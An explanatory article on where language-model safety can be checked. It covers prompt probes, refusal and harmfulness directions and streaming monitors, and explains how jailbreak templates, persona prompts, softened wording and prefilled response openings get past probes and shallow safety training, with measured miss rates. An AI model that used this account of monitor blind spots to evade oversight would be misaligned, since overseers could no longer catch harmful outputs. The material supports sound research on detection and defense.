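# Safety failures that emerge while a language model is writing its response

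## How a language model writes a response, and where its safety can be checked

A large language model is a program that predicts which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, then train it further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse to help anyone cause harm. Despite this training, models sometimes comply with requests they should refuse, and a large part of AI safety research is measuring how often this happens and catching it when it does.

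Researchers can look for safety failures in the request or in the response. Checking the request takes less computation and can be done before the model writes anything. Some groups also examine the model's internal state when it finishes reading the request, on the theory that this state already reflects whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. But a model writes its response piece by piece, and each piece changes the probabilities of what follows. A response can therefore become unsafe even if nothing in the request, or in the model's state after reading it, indicated that it would. How often this happens is an empirical question, and answering it first requires some technical tools.

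### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes its response in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that is the main subject of Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

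In *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a toy example with four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Decoding means repeatedly computing probabilities, choosing a token and appending it until the model produces a token that marks the end.

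Write x for the prompt, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the response y. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor, p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), is the probability of the token at position t given the prompt and all earlier response tokens. Only the first factor depends on the prompt alone.

Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same response every time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the result tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems sample instead, drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a lower temperature favors those tokens more. In the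 toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 flattens the probabilities of the four words to 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. Temperature can therefore change how often an unlikely opening turns up, even though it is not part of the prompt or the model's weights.

When a model samples its responses, the same prompt can produce many different ones, and some may be harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines "harmful reachability" as the total probability of all continuations, up to a set length, that a judge would label harmful. One safe response does not show that the others are safe. For example, if a prompt has a harmful reachability of 2% and its greedy response is a refusal, repeated tests with greedy decoding will always record a refusal. Fifty independent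 samples, however, have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one harmful response.

Diffusion language models, the subject of *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), start with a response made up of blanks and fill them in over a series of steps rather than writing from left to right. "The first token" therefore means less for them. The debate over what a prompt determines is mostly about models that write from left to right.

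### What the model receives, and two meanings of "prefill"

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, describes how a template joins the messages and inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking. The formats differ, even between models built from the same base. In many of them, the prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The last token of a prompt is therefore often a formatting token that is the same for every request, so any information about the request in the model's state at that position must have come from earlier positions.

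A developer can also "prefill" the response by placing its opening text after the marker, and the model will continue from there. The guide gives a harmless example in which the developer supplies the first characters of a structured data record so that the model completes the record without introductory remarks. With models that write out their reasoning before answering, prefilling the answer field closes the reasoning block before the model has written in it, while prefilling the reasoning field leaves the block open.

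"Prefill" has two meanings. Engineers use it for the single pass over the prompt before the model produces any token. Kazei uses it this way, and so does Doda's *Before the Last Token* (2026), which studies a "prefill-time failure" in safety classifiers. The "prefilling attacks" discussed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) instead supply the first tokens of the response. It is safest to keep "prefilling" for this second meaning and to call the pass over the prompt "processing the prompt".

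### Hidden states, and why the prompt's never change

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token position. This list is a vector called a hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so each position has 29 hidden states, including the input vector, and each hidden state contains 2,048 numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to score every possible next token.

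The prompt representation consists of the hidden states over the prompt. Many researchers use only those at the last prompt token because, according to Kazei, they summarise the whole prompt, come immediately before the first response token, and have not yet been influenced by any response token.

Information passes between positions only through a mechanism called attention. *Transformers*, another chapter of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), first describes a simplified version in which the output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors at positions up to and including i. In practice, the model computes scores for every pair of positions at once. A mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. Without the mask, the model could use the next word during training instead of learning to predict it.

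In the first layer, the hidden state at position 5 depends only on tokens 1 to 5. In the second layer, it depends on the first-layer states at positions 1 to 5, none of which depends on later tokens. The same holds at every layer above. So when the model appends a response token, the hidden states over the prompt don't change, though later positions can draw on them.

When a prompt leads to a refusal in one sample and a harmful answer in the next, no classifier that reads only the prompt representation can tell the two cases apart, because that representation is identical both times. The classifier can at most estimate the probability of each outcome. The difference between the outcomes lies in the response tokens and in the hidden states at their positions.

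### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. To train one, a researcher collects hidden states with known labels, for instance from harmful and harmless requests, and adjusts the weights until the probe gives the two groups clearly different probabilities.

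Depending on the labels used to train it, a probe can learn to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the model will refuse, or whether the finished response will contain harm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separates recognition of harm from support for refusal. It measures recognition by how well a linear probe divides harmful prompts from harmless ones. For refusal, it converts the hidden state into scores over the vocabulary and checks how strongly they favour refusing. A state could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A probe's estimate, at a given token position, of the probability that the model will refuse is a refusal score.

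Kazei gives two reasons why a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. The model may not use the information that the probe finds, and the probe may be detecting features of the question that any program could extract from the text. For example, if the harmful requests in a training set tend to mention weapons and the harmless ones recipes, a classifier that only counts words will be nearly as accurate. Kazei proposes training a second classifier on the prompt's text alone and attributing to the hidden state only the accuracy that the probe gains over that classifier. Research on safety probes would benefit from making this comparison more often.

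### Measuring attacks and alarms

Suppose a researcher tries an attack on ten harmful requests, and a judge (a person, or more often another language model) finds four of the responses harmful. The attack success rate is then 40%. Qi and colleagues use this name only for tests that involve an attack, and call the share of harmful responses the harmfulness rate when there is no attack.

A monitor then scores the ten responses from 0 to 1. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six safe ones get 0.7, 0.5, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the monitor flags responses that score above 0.45, it flags five, three of them harmful.

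- Recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 3 of 5, or 60%.

All of these change with the threshold, but AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the responses. It is the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random safe one. Here, the harmful response scores higher in 21 of the 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

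Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, which is easy to forget when reading results from a balanced test set. If the same monitor checks 100,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 75 of the harmful ones and raises 33,300 false alarms, so about one alarm in 445 is real.

A monitor that scores a response at every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) therefore counts a safe response as a false positive if it triggers even one alarm. Within-prompt AUROC, which compares only responses to the same prompt, also matters for responses in progress. A score computed from the prompt alone is the same for every response to that prompt, so its within-prompt AUROC is exactly 0.5 when ties count as half, however well it does across different prompts.

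### Four places to judge safety

| Where | What the judge has to go on | When a verdict is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The words of the request | Before the model runs |
| Prompt representation | Hidden states over the prompt | Before the first response token |
| Partial response | The prompt and the tokens so far, or their hidden states | At any token, in time to stop the rest |
| Finished response | The whole exchange | After the model has stopped writing |

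Prompt-only evaluation covers the first two rows. A probe on the hidden states in the second row adds very little computation, because the model produces those states anyway. Reading only the last prompt token takes even less, but as Doda observes, safety monitoring then depends on a single readout at a single position. A judge of the finished response has the most evidence but runs last, possibly after the user has read the text.

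A streaming monitor works in the third row because it scores the response while the model is writing, and it can stop the response partway. The second and third rows can differ by a single token. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states right after the first response token to forecast whether the finished response will be harmful. This makes it a partial-response method rather than prompt-only evaluation, because the hidden state at that position depends on which token the model sampled, and the prompt representation cannot contain that information.

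### When a failure emerges during decoding

Let rₜ be the probability that the finished response will be harmful, given the prompt and the first t tokens of the response. Before the model writes anything, this probability is r₀, which depends only on the prompt. When the model samples its tokens, rₜ equals the average of the values it could take one token later, weighted by the probability of each token. So if one possible next token would raise the risk, at least one other would lower it. When the response is finished, r is either 1 or 0.

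A safety failure emerges during decoding when the response is harmful even though r₀ was well below 1. It emerges at the tokens where r rose. The cutoff for "well below 1" is a choice, and a study that requires r₀ to be below 0.5 will count fewer cases than one that requires it to be below 0.95.

Under greedy decoding, this definition is hard to apply. The prompt fixes the whole response, so r₀ is always 0 or 1, but running the model may be the only way to find out which. In a weaker sense, defined relative to a judge, a failure emerges during decoding when the judge could not have predicted the harm from the prompt or its hidden states but could predict it from something in the response. The strong sense applies if the same prompt produces both safe and harmful responses, and no better probe will change that. If a probe on the prompt merely missed the failure, only the weak sense applies,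 and a better probe might show that the failure was predictable from the prompt.

People who discuss "early" and "late" failures often run together three separate moments.

Harm becomes visible at the harm onset, the position of the first token that carries harmful content. A careful reader can mark this position from the text alone.

Commitment is the point at which r comes close to 1 and stays there. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a way to find it by studying "critical windows", short stretches of writing in which some feature of the output is decided. The test is to cut off the end of a response, have the same model write it again, and see whether the feature comes back. If only the last few sentences of a story about a cat are removed, the new ending will probably still be about the cat. If everything from the cat's first appearance onward is removed, the new version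 may feature a dog. The same test works when the feature is whether the response is safe or unsafe. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a related idea for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. It treats the model as committed once the probabilities it assigns to those answers have stabilised, which can happen before the answer appears in the text. The paper cautions that the words written between commitment and the answer may still contribute to the answer.

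Finally, there is the first position at which a probe can detect the coming harm, usually the position where its score first crosses a threshold. This position depends on the probe as much as on the model. A poor probe may detect the harm only after the model has written it. A sensitive probe may detect a raised risk while the outcome is still open, so early detection doesn't prove that the model had already committed to the harmful output.

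Consider a response that complies from its first token but reaches harmful detail only at token 80. Is this a failure that emerged during decoding? The harm onset alone cannot answer that. Suppose a researcher keeps part of the response, has the model write the rest a hundred times, and counts how often the result is harmful. Any of these invented patterns would fit the same text:

| | Nothing kept but the prompt | First token kept | First 60 tokens kept | First 80 tokens kept |
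|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt settles it | 97% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| The opening settles it | 40% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| It is settled late | 5% | 6% | 55% | 100% |

In the top row, a good score on the prompt would have caught the failure, so it did not emerge during decoding, although the text looked harmless for 79 tokens. In the middle row, the failure emerged at the first token, before any harm was visible. Only in the bottom row do a late onset and a late decision occur together. A definition based on visible harm would have classed all three as late failures.

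### The argument for scoring prompts

The case for prompt-only evaluation has a simple structure.

1. The model's state at the end of the prompt shows whether a request is harmful.
2. That state settles whether the model refuses.
3. What the opening of the response settles holds for the rest.

Therefore scoring prompts is enough to evaluate safety.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, come close to stating the first two premises. They reason that a harmful response requires both a harmful instruction and a model that complies with it. Their system, SafeSwitch, estimates the probability of each with a separate probe before decoding, then multiplies the two. A request with a 0.9 probability of being harmful and a 0.1 probability of compliance gets a risk of 0.09.

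The architecture also supports the second premise. The final hidden state at the last prompt token determines the probabilities of the first response token. If refusals and compliant answers begin with different words, that state also determines the probability of a refusal. The third premise rests on a pattern in language. Qi and colleagues explain that text that begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it, and that a model will learn this from ordinary writing. They also argue that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few response tokens, which they call shallow alignment. If so, the start of the response largely determines whether it is safe, which seems a good reason to check safety there or just before it.

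*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to evaluate whole models without generating any text. Usually, a model answers hostile prompts and a second model judges the answers. Lin and colleagues object that this method takes more computation with every token, gives noisy verdicts, and shows only the final behaviour, even though a refusal that looks sound may come from brittle pattern matching. Their proposal is harder to refute than it first appears. A prompt-based score can rank models, or compare two stages of training, without getting each response right. A few striking counterexamples would therefore not refute it, as long as its errors are rare or spread evenly enough not to change the ranking.

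A harmful request whose hidden states look like those of a harmless one would be evidence against the first premise. A miss by a single probe is only weak evidence of such a case, because another probe, or the same probe at another position, might detect the harm. The premise also doesn't cover harmless requests that lead to harmful responses. SafeSwitch's multiplication would give these a risk near zero, whatever the model went on to write.

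The second premise can hold even when a model complies with a request it has evidently registered as harmful, because the model's state at the end of the prompt could already have determined that it would comply. The premise fails when the same state precedes a refusal in one sample and compliance in another. It also fails when a user supplies the opening of the response, because the state then has no effect on how the response begins.

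Harm that appears late in a response refutes the third premise only if the outcome was still open after the opening, as in the bottom row of the table above. This happens when a refusal turns into an answer halfway through, or when a chain of reasoning starts out headed for refusal and ends in compliance. A response that begins by complying and then breaks off to refuse also counts against the premise, because a score based on the opening would overstate the danger. Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening, get around the second premise. They work only to the extent that the third is true, because the supplied opening is useless to the attacker unless the rest of the response follows from it.

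## What the prompt's internal representation reveals

The best results for prompt-only evaluation come from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), which aims to keep models refusing at high sampling temperatures. To predict quickly which requests a model would refuse under greedy decoding, the paper uses a linear probe trained on the hidden state at the last prompt token. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.992 to 0.996 across seven open models, so in more than 99% of pairs it scored a request the model later refused above one it later answered.

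The probe is small, with at most 5,121 learned parameters. To produce its training data, each model answered 1,000 plain requests, half of them harmful, using greedy decoding, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, marked which responses were refusals. Howard and colleagues then tested the probe on 500 more requests and chose a threshold score below which their system could skip further checks for refusal. Depending on the model, 205 to 275 of the 500 requests scored below that threshold, and the model had refused at most one of those.

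Refusals are easy to predict partly because they begin alike. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests from one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". The model computes the first response token from its state at the last prompt token, so that state must contain considerable information about whether the response will begin this way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used this regularity to estimate the chance of a refusal without generating a response, based on the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin refusals.

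These results support the second premise more than the first, because the probe predicts refusal, and a model can refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one. The test was also fairly easy. None of the requests were jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and Howard and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that have it. They also used the same 500 requests to choose which layer to read, which probably inflates the score a little.

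A classifier that uses only a prompt's wording might detect harmfulness almost as well as one that uses the model's hidden states, when the prompts are similar to those in the training set. On such prompts, in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), hidden-state classifiers separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998. A TF-IDF classifier, which only weighs words and word pairs by how distinctive they are, reached 0.96 to 0.98. A near-perfect score on plain requests is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state contains anything beyond the wording.

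### SafeSwitch

SafeSwitch, the system by Han and colleagues, uses its probes to estimate a probability of harmfulness and a probability of compliance. If the product of the two exceeds 0.5, the system adds a second set of weights, called a refusal head, to the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into token scores. Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on GPT-4-written refusals that include explanations, so that it raises the scores of tokens used in refusals.

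SafeSwitch reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests on the SORRY-Bench benchmark from 58% to 7%. Leaving the refusal head on all the time reduced compliance further, to 2%, but lowered the model's score on a test of general instruction-following from 32.6 to 17.2. With SafeSwitch, that score was 30.6. SafeSwitch also made the model more cautious with safe requests that look harmful, where its score dropped from 73.5 to 62.5.

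Han and colleagues measure their probes by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the pair of probes read the last few layers at the last prompt token, they scored above 85%, at least four points better than a single probe trained to predict harmful responses directly. But the version of SafeSwitch that produced the results above waits until the model has written three tokens, which raises the F1 score above 90% on Llama-3.1-8B. The extra tokens make the compliance probe more accurate and the harmfulness probe less accurate, so the system estimates harmfulness from the prompt and compliance from the start of the response.

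The improvement could mean that the prompt had not determined whether the model would comply, or that it had but the compliance probe was bad at detecting this. The F1 scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Some of the errors are in detecting harmfulness itself. The probes did worst on topics such as religious promotion and financial advice, and they often missed a harmful request hidden among harmless ones. They also tended to do worse on the categories of request the model complied with most often, where a warning would be most useful.

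### What a probe learns from its labels

The two SafeSwitch probes learn from different labels. The harmfulness probe learns from labels of whether a request is harmful, which a person can assign without running any model. The compliance probe, like the probe of Howard and colleagues, learns from labels of what the model did.

A probe trained on request labels isn't trained to capture differences in which requests models refuse. Training it on whether the model refused or answered can capture these differences, but the probe also learns the model's mistakes. If a model regularly answers harmful requests phrased as history questions, an accurate refusal probe will give those requests a low score, which correctly predicts that the model won't refuse but fails to flag the requests as harmful.

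On plain requests, labels for whether the request is harmful nearly match labels for whether the model refuses it, because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. A probe trained on such data could have learned either property, and its accuracy on similar data won't show which. Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses are more informative, because the two labels differ there.

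### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these cases to compare two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template text that follows it, which is also the last token of the prompt. They had noticed that models refuse far less often when the template tokens are missing, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens.

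Researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the hidden states of harmful requests that the model answered and of harmless requests that it refused. At the last instruction token, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last prompt token, they grouped by whether the model refused.

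Zhao and colleagues consider the objection that the model may answer some harmful requests because it misjudges them as harmless. If so, the grouping at the last prompt token could still reflect harmfulness as the model represents it. To test this, they took the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at each position. This gave a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

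Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of a harmless request can make the model refuse it, so refusals alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". The refusal direction seems to make words of refusal more likely whatever they mean in context, whereas the harmfulness direction changes whether the model judges the request to be harmful.

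Mishra and colleagues confirmed the difference between the positions on 15 models, using requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the request ranks these the same way in both models, so it cannot match the behaviour of both. Their statistic is zero for such a score and rises the more closely each model's scores follow its own refusals. They applied it to Latent Guard, a monitor by Zhao and colleagues that compares a prompt's hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. The statistic was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. For comparison, the model's own probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45.

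The first premise is therefore wrong on a detail if "the end of the prompt" means the last prompt token. Many safety probes read that position, but it mostly contains information that predicts the model's behaviour. The better place to look for harmfulness is a few tokens earlier.

Harmfulness is not a single quantity there either. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed a harm direction v for each of 11 categories, such as fraud or privacy violation, and a general harm direction g (scaled to length 1) from all categories together. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

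residual = v − (v · g) g

The residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction, g, so a probe that measured only g could not detect it. Adding some residuals to harmless requests nevertheless made three models more likely to call those requests harmful, and sometimes to refuse them. Across categories, the residuals that raised "harmful" verdicts most also tended to cause the most refusals, but there were exceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate of "harmful" verdicts by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time, while the residual for illegal activity raised that rate by just 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

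Jailbreaks can weaken the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal, or both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B during three types of successful attack. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Prompts that hid the request in computer code suppressed both. Prompts that rewrote the request in more innocent terms suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. The model complied anyway, so an active refusal signal should not be treated as a decision to refuse.

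### Softer wording weakens the harm signal

If the state at the last instruction token represented what a request asks for, rewording the request should not matter much. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B-IT got eight attempts at each version, and Karne counted a version as answered if at least one attempt complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one, two graders agreed that 297 had drawn at least one harmful answer.

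The harmfulness signal fell along with the refusals. Karne measured it in standard deviations above the average for ordinary harmless prompts. It was between 3.1 and 4.9 for requests that the model refused and between 1.2 and 1.5 for those it answered. Karne then set two probes and a version of Latent Guard to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On the indirect versions, they caught 66% to 71% of the requests that the model refused but only 21% to 24% of those it answered. Their AUROC on the same versions was still 0.83 to 0.92, because AUROC gives equal weight to requests that the model would have refused anyway.

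These results fit poorly with the claim by Zhao and colleagues that a model's representation of harmfulness is more robust than its refusals. Mishra and colleagues tested that claim on 2,248 reworded prompts, including harmful prompts that looked innocent and harmless prompts that looked alarming. They set every monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The model refused 32% of the harmful prompts, while Latent Guard flagged 23% when it read the last instruction token and 44% when it read the last prompt token.

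The 44% is weaker evidence for prompt-only evaluation than it appears, because much of the gain came from responses that were already close to refusals. Mishra and colleagues had counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They audited 135 responses to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The position that detects more harm also follows the model's own decision, so it is a poor check on requests that the model is ready to answer.

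A prompt can still contain evidence of harm when the harm signal is low. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a classifier that uses only the text of a prompt, on harmful and harmless requests in all three degrees of bluntness. Among new harmful requests that Gemma answered in their indirect form, the share the classifier caught rose from 24% to 89%. False alarms on harmless requests with violent vocabulary also rose, from 0.4% to 9%. The harm was recognisable from the text, but the original classifier had learned to detect blunt wording instead.

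### The same requests inside jailbreak templates

Doda examined this kind of miss position by position. The study used SafeSwitch-type probes, which read the last prompt token and are trained only on plain harmful and harmless requests. For Llama, Doda used the probe released by Han and colleagues, and trained matching ones for Mistral and OLMo3. Each probe scored harmful requests from SORRY-Bench that were not in its training data, first on their own and then inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play, obfuscation or extra instructions. It also scored prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

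| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless but alarming questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The comparison is well designed because the first two rows use the same harmful request. The probes also caught at least 96% of plain requests from two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar requests are not the problem. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the probes already raise many false alarms, as the last row shows.

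One possible explanation is that the probe is too small. Its first layer compresses the hidden state into 64 weighted sums, so it loses any information those sums leave out. Doda widened the layer in steps to 1,024 sums. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, barely changed for Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell for OLMo3 (63.6% to 55.7%).

Doda computed the average difference in hidden states between the jailbreaks that the probe missed and harmless training prompts, then measured how much of this difference the 64 sums could register. They registered 3.5% for Llama, 2.4% for Mistral and 3.2% for OLMo3, compared with 9% to 13% of the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so 64 sums chosen at random would register about 1.6% of any given difference (64 ÷ 4,096). By that standard, the Llama probe is only about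 twice as sensitive as a random one to what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks. These results suggest that training on plain requests doesn't teach the probe to pick up the features that matter for wrapped ones, even if a wider layer has room for more information.

Doda also found that, within what the probe can detect, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks closely resembles that between plain harmful and harmless prompts. This fits the idea that the probe catches a jailbreak when its last hidden state still resembles that of a plain harmful request. But some resemblance was inevitable because the probe itself sorted the jailbreaks into caught and missed.

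Doda then ran the same probes at every position in the prompt. In 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model, the original request appeared word for word inside the template and could be located automatically. In all of these cases, the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere in the request and fell back below it by the last token. For Llama, the score's peak within the request averaged 0.998, and its value at the last token averaged 0.174.

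Using the highest score at any position does not solve the problem, because it flagged every harmless XSTest question as well as every jailbreak on all three models. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores elsewhere are unreliable, and a single false high score is enough to flag a prompt. If each position had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens would be flagged 99.4% of the time. The result also weakens the evidence from the previous step. Harmless questions reached an average maximum of 0.998 on Llama too, so a high score somewhere inside a harmful request does not by itself show that the probe detected the harm.

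What worked better was to look at the whole sequence of hidden states over the user's text. Doda reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which produces its own typical range of values. A new prompt of T tokens, with reduced states z, gets the score

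s = [log p(z | harmful model) − log p(z | harmless model)] ÷ T

so a prompt scores high when the model fitted to harmful prompts explains its sequence better. Dividing by T stops long prompts from getting extreme scores merely because they are long. This method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. False positives on XSTest fell to 9.5%, 15.0% and 6.0%.

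Doda presents the trajectory method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. This caution is justified because the test included no harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so the method may be responding partly to the templates. Mishra and colleagues ran that comparison on Latent Guard, using harmful and harmless requests in the same style of jailbreak wrapping. The share of harmful prompts it passed plus the share of harmless prompts it flagged came to between 0.78 and 0.96 on every model, while random guessing would give 1. A similar test of the trajectory method would show how much of its success depends on the request rather than the template.

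### Unread evidence and evidence that does not exist yet

The failures in Doda's study all occur before the model writes anything. The request in the prompt is harmful whatever the model does with it, and a better classifier could detect it. Karne's fine-tuned text classifier shows that such improvements are possible. We can't infer from either result how often safety failures emerge during decoding, and Doda did not test whether the models would have complied with the requests that the probes missed.

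A model can still fail during decoding even when the prompt has been read perfectly. Suppose a request is certainly harmful and the model complies in 30% of samples. Blocking the request misclassifies the 70% of responses that would have been refusals, while allowing it lets through the 30% that are harmful.

Some evidence appears only after decoding begins. Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness signal again over the response and found that it was strong for attacks that had rewritten the request in innocent terms, even though these attacks had suppressed it at the prompt. They measured each type of attack at the response position where its signals peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find, and by then the model may have been processing harmful text it had already written. A monitor reading the response could still use the signal. However, the signal's late appearance does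 not show that the outcome was still undecided when the response began, because a prompt can hide its harmfulness from a probe and still make a harmful response almost certain.

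## Safety training concentrated in the first tokens of a response

Safety training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an aligned model. Qi and colleagues call the alignment shallow if this training changes the base model's token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the response, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call it deep if the model can still refuse after beginning a harmful response.

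Qi and colleagues don't say how many tokens count as a few. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, formalize the idea with two positions, t₁ and t₂. Before t₁, the aligned model's probabilities closely match its safety training data. After t₂, its probabilities are within a small distance of the base model's.

Shallow alignment can look perfect in ordinary tests. Let h be a harmful response to prompt x, with first token h₁. Its probability is

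p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product to zero by lowering only the first factor, even if the second stays at 1. The model would then never write h unaided, but would always complete it once h₁ was in place.

### The evidence for shallow alignment

On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test how much safety these openings provide on their own, Qi and colleagues began the responses of both models' base versions with refusal openings and had the models generate the rest.

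| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the aligned versions gave harmful responses to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the instructions. Supplying five words therefore made a base model about as safe as an aligned one. This means training could make a model appear safe just by changing how its responses begin.

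To check whether real safety training takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models at each token position using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(aligned ‖ base) = Σ p_aligned(v) × ln [p_aligned(v) ÷ p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose only two continuations are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. At the first position, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and the aligned model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(4.75) + 0.05 × ln(0.0625), or about 1.34. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the base model gives 0.02 and 0.98, and the aligned model gives 0.03 and 0.97. The divergence is now only about 0.002, so safety training has made almost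 no difference at that point.

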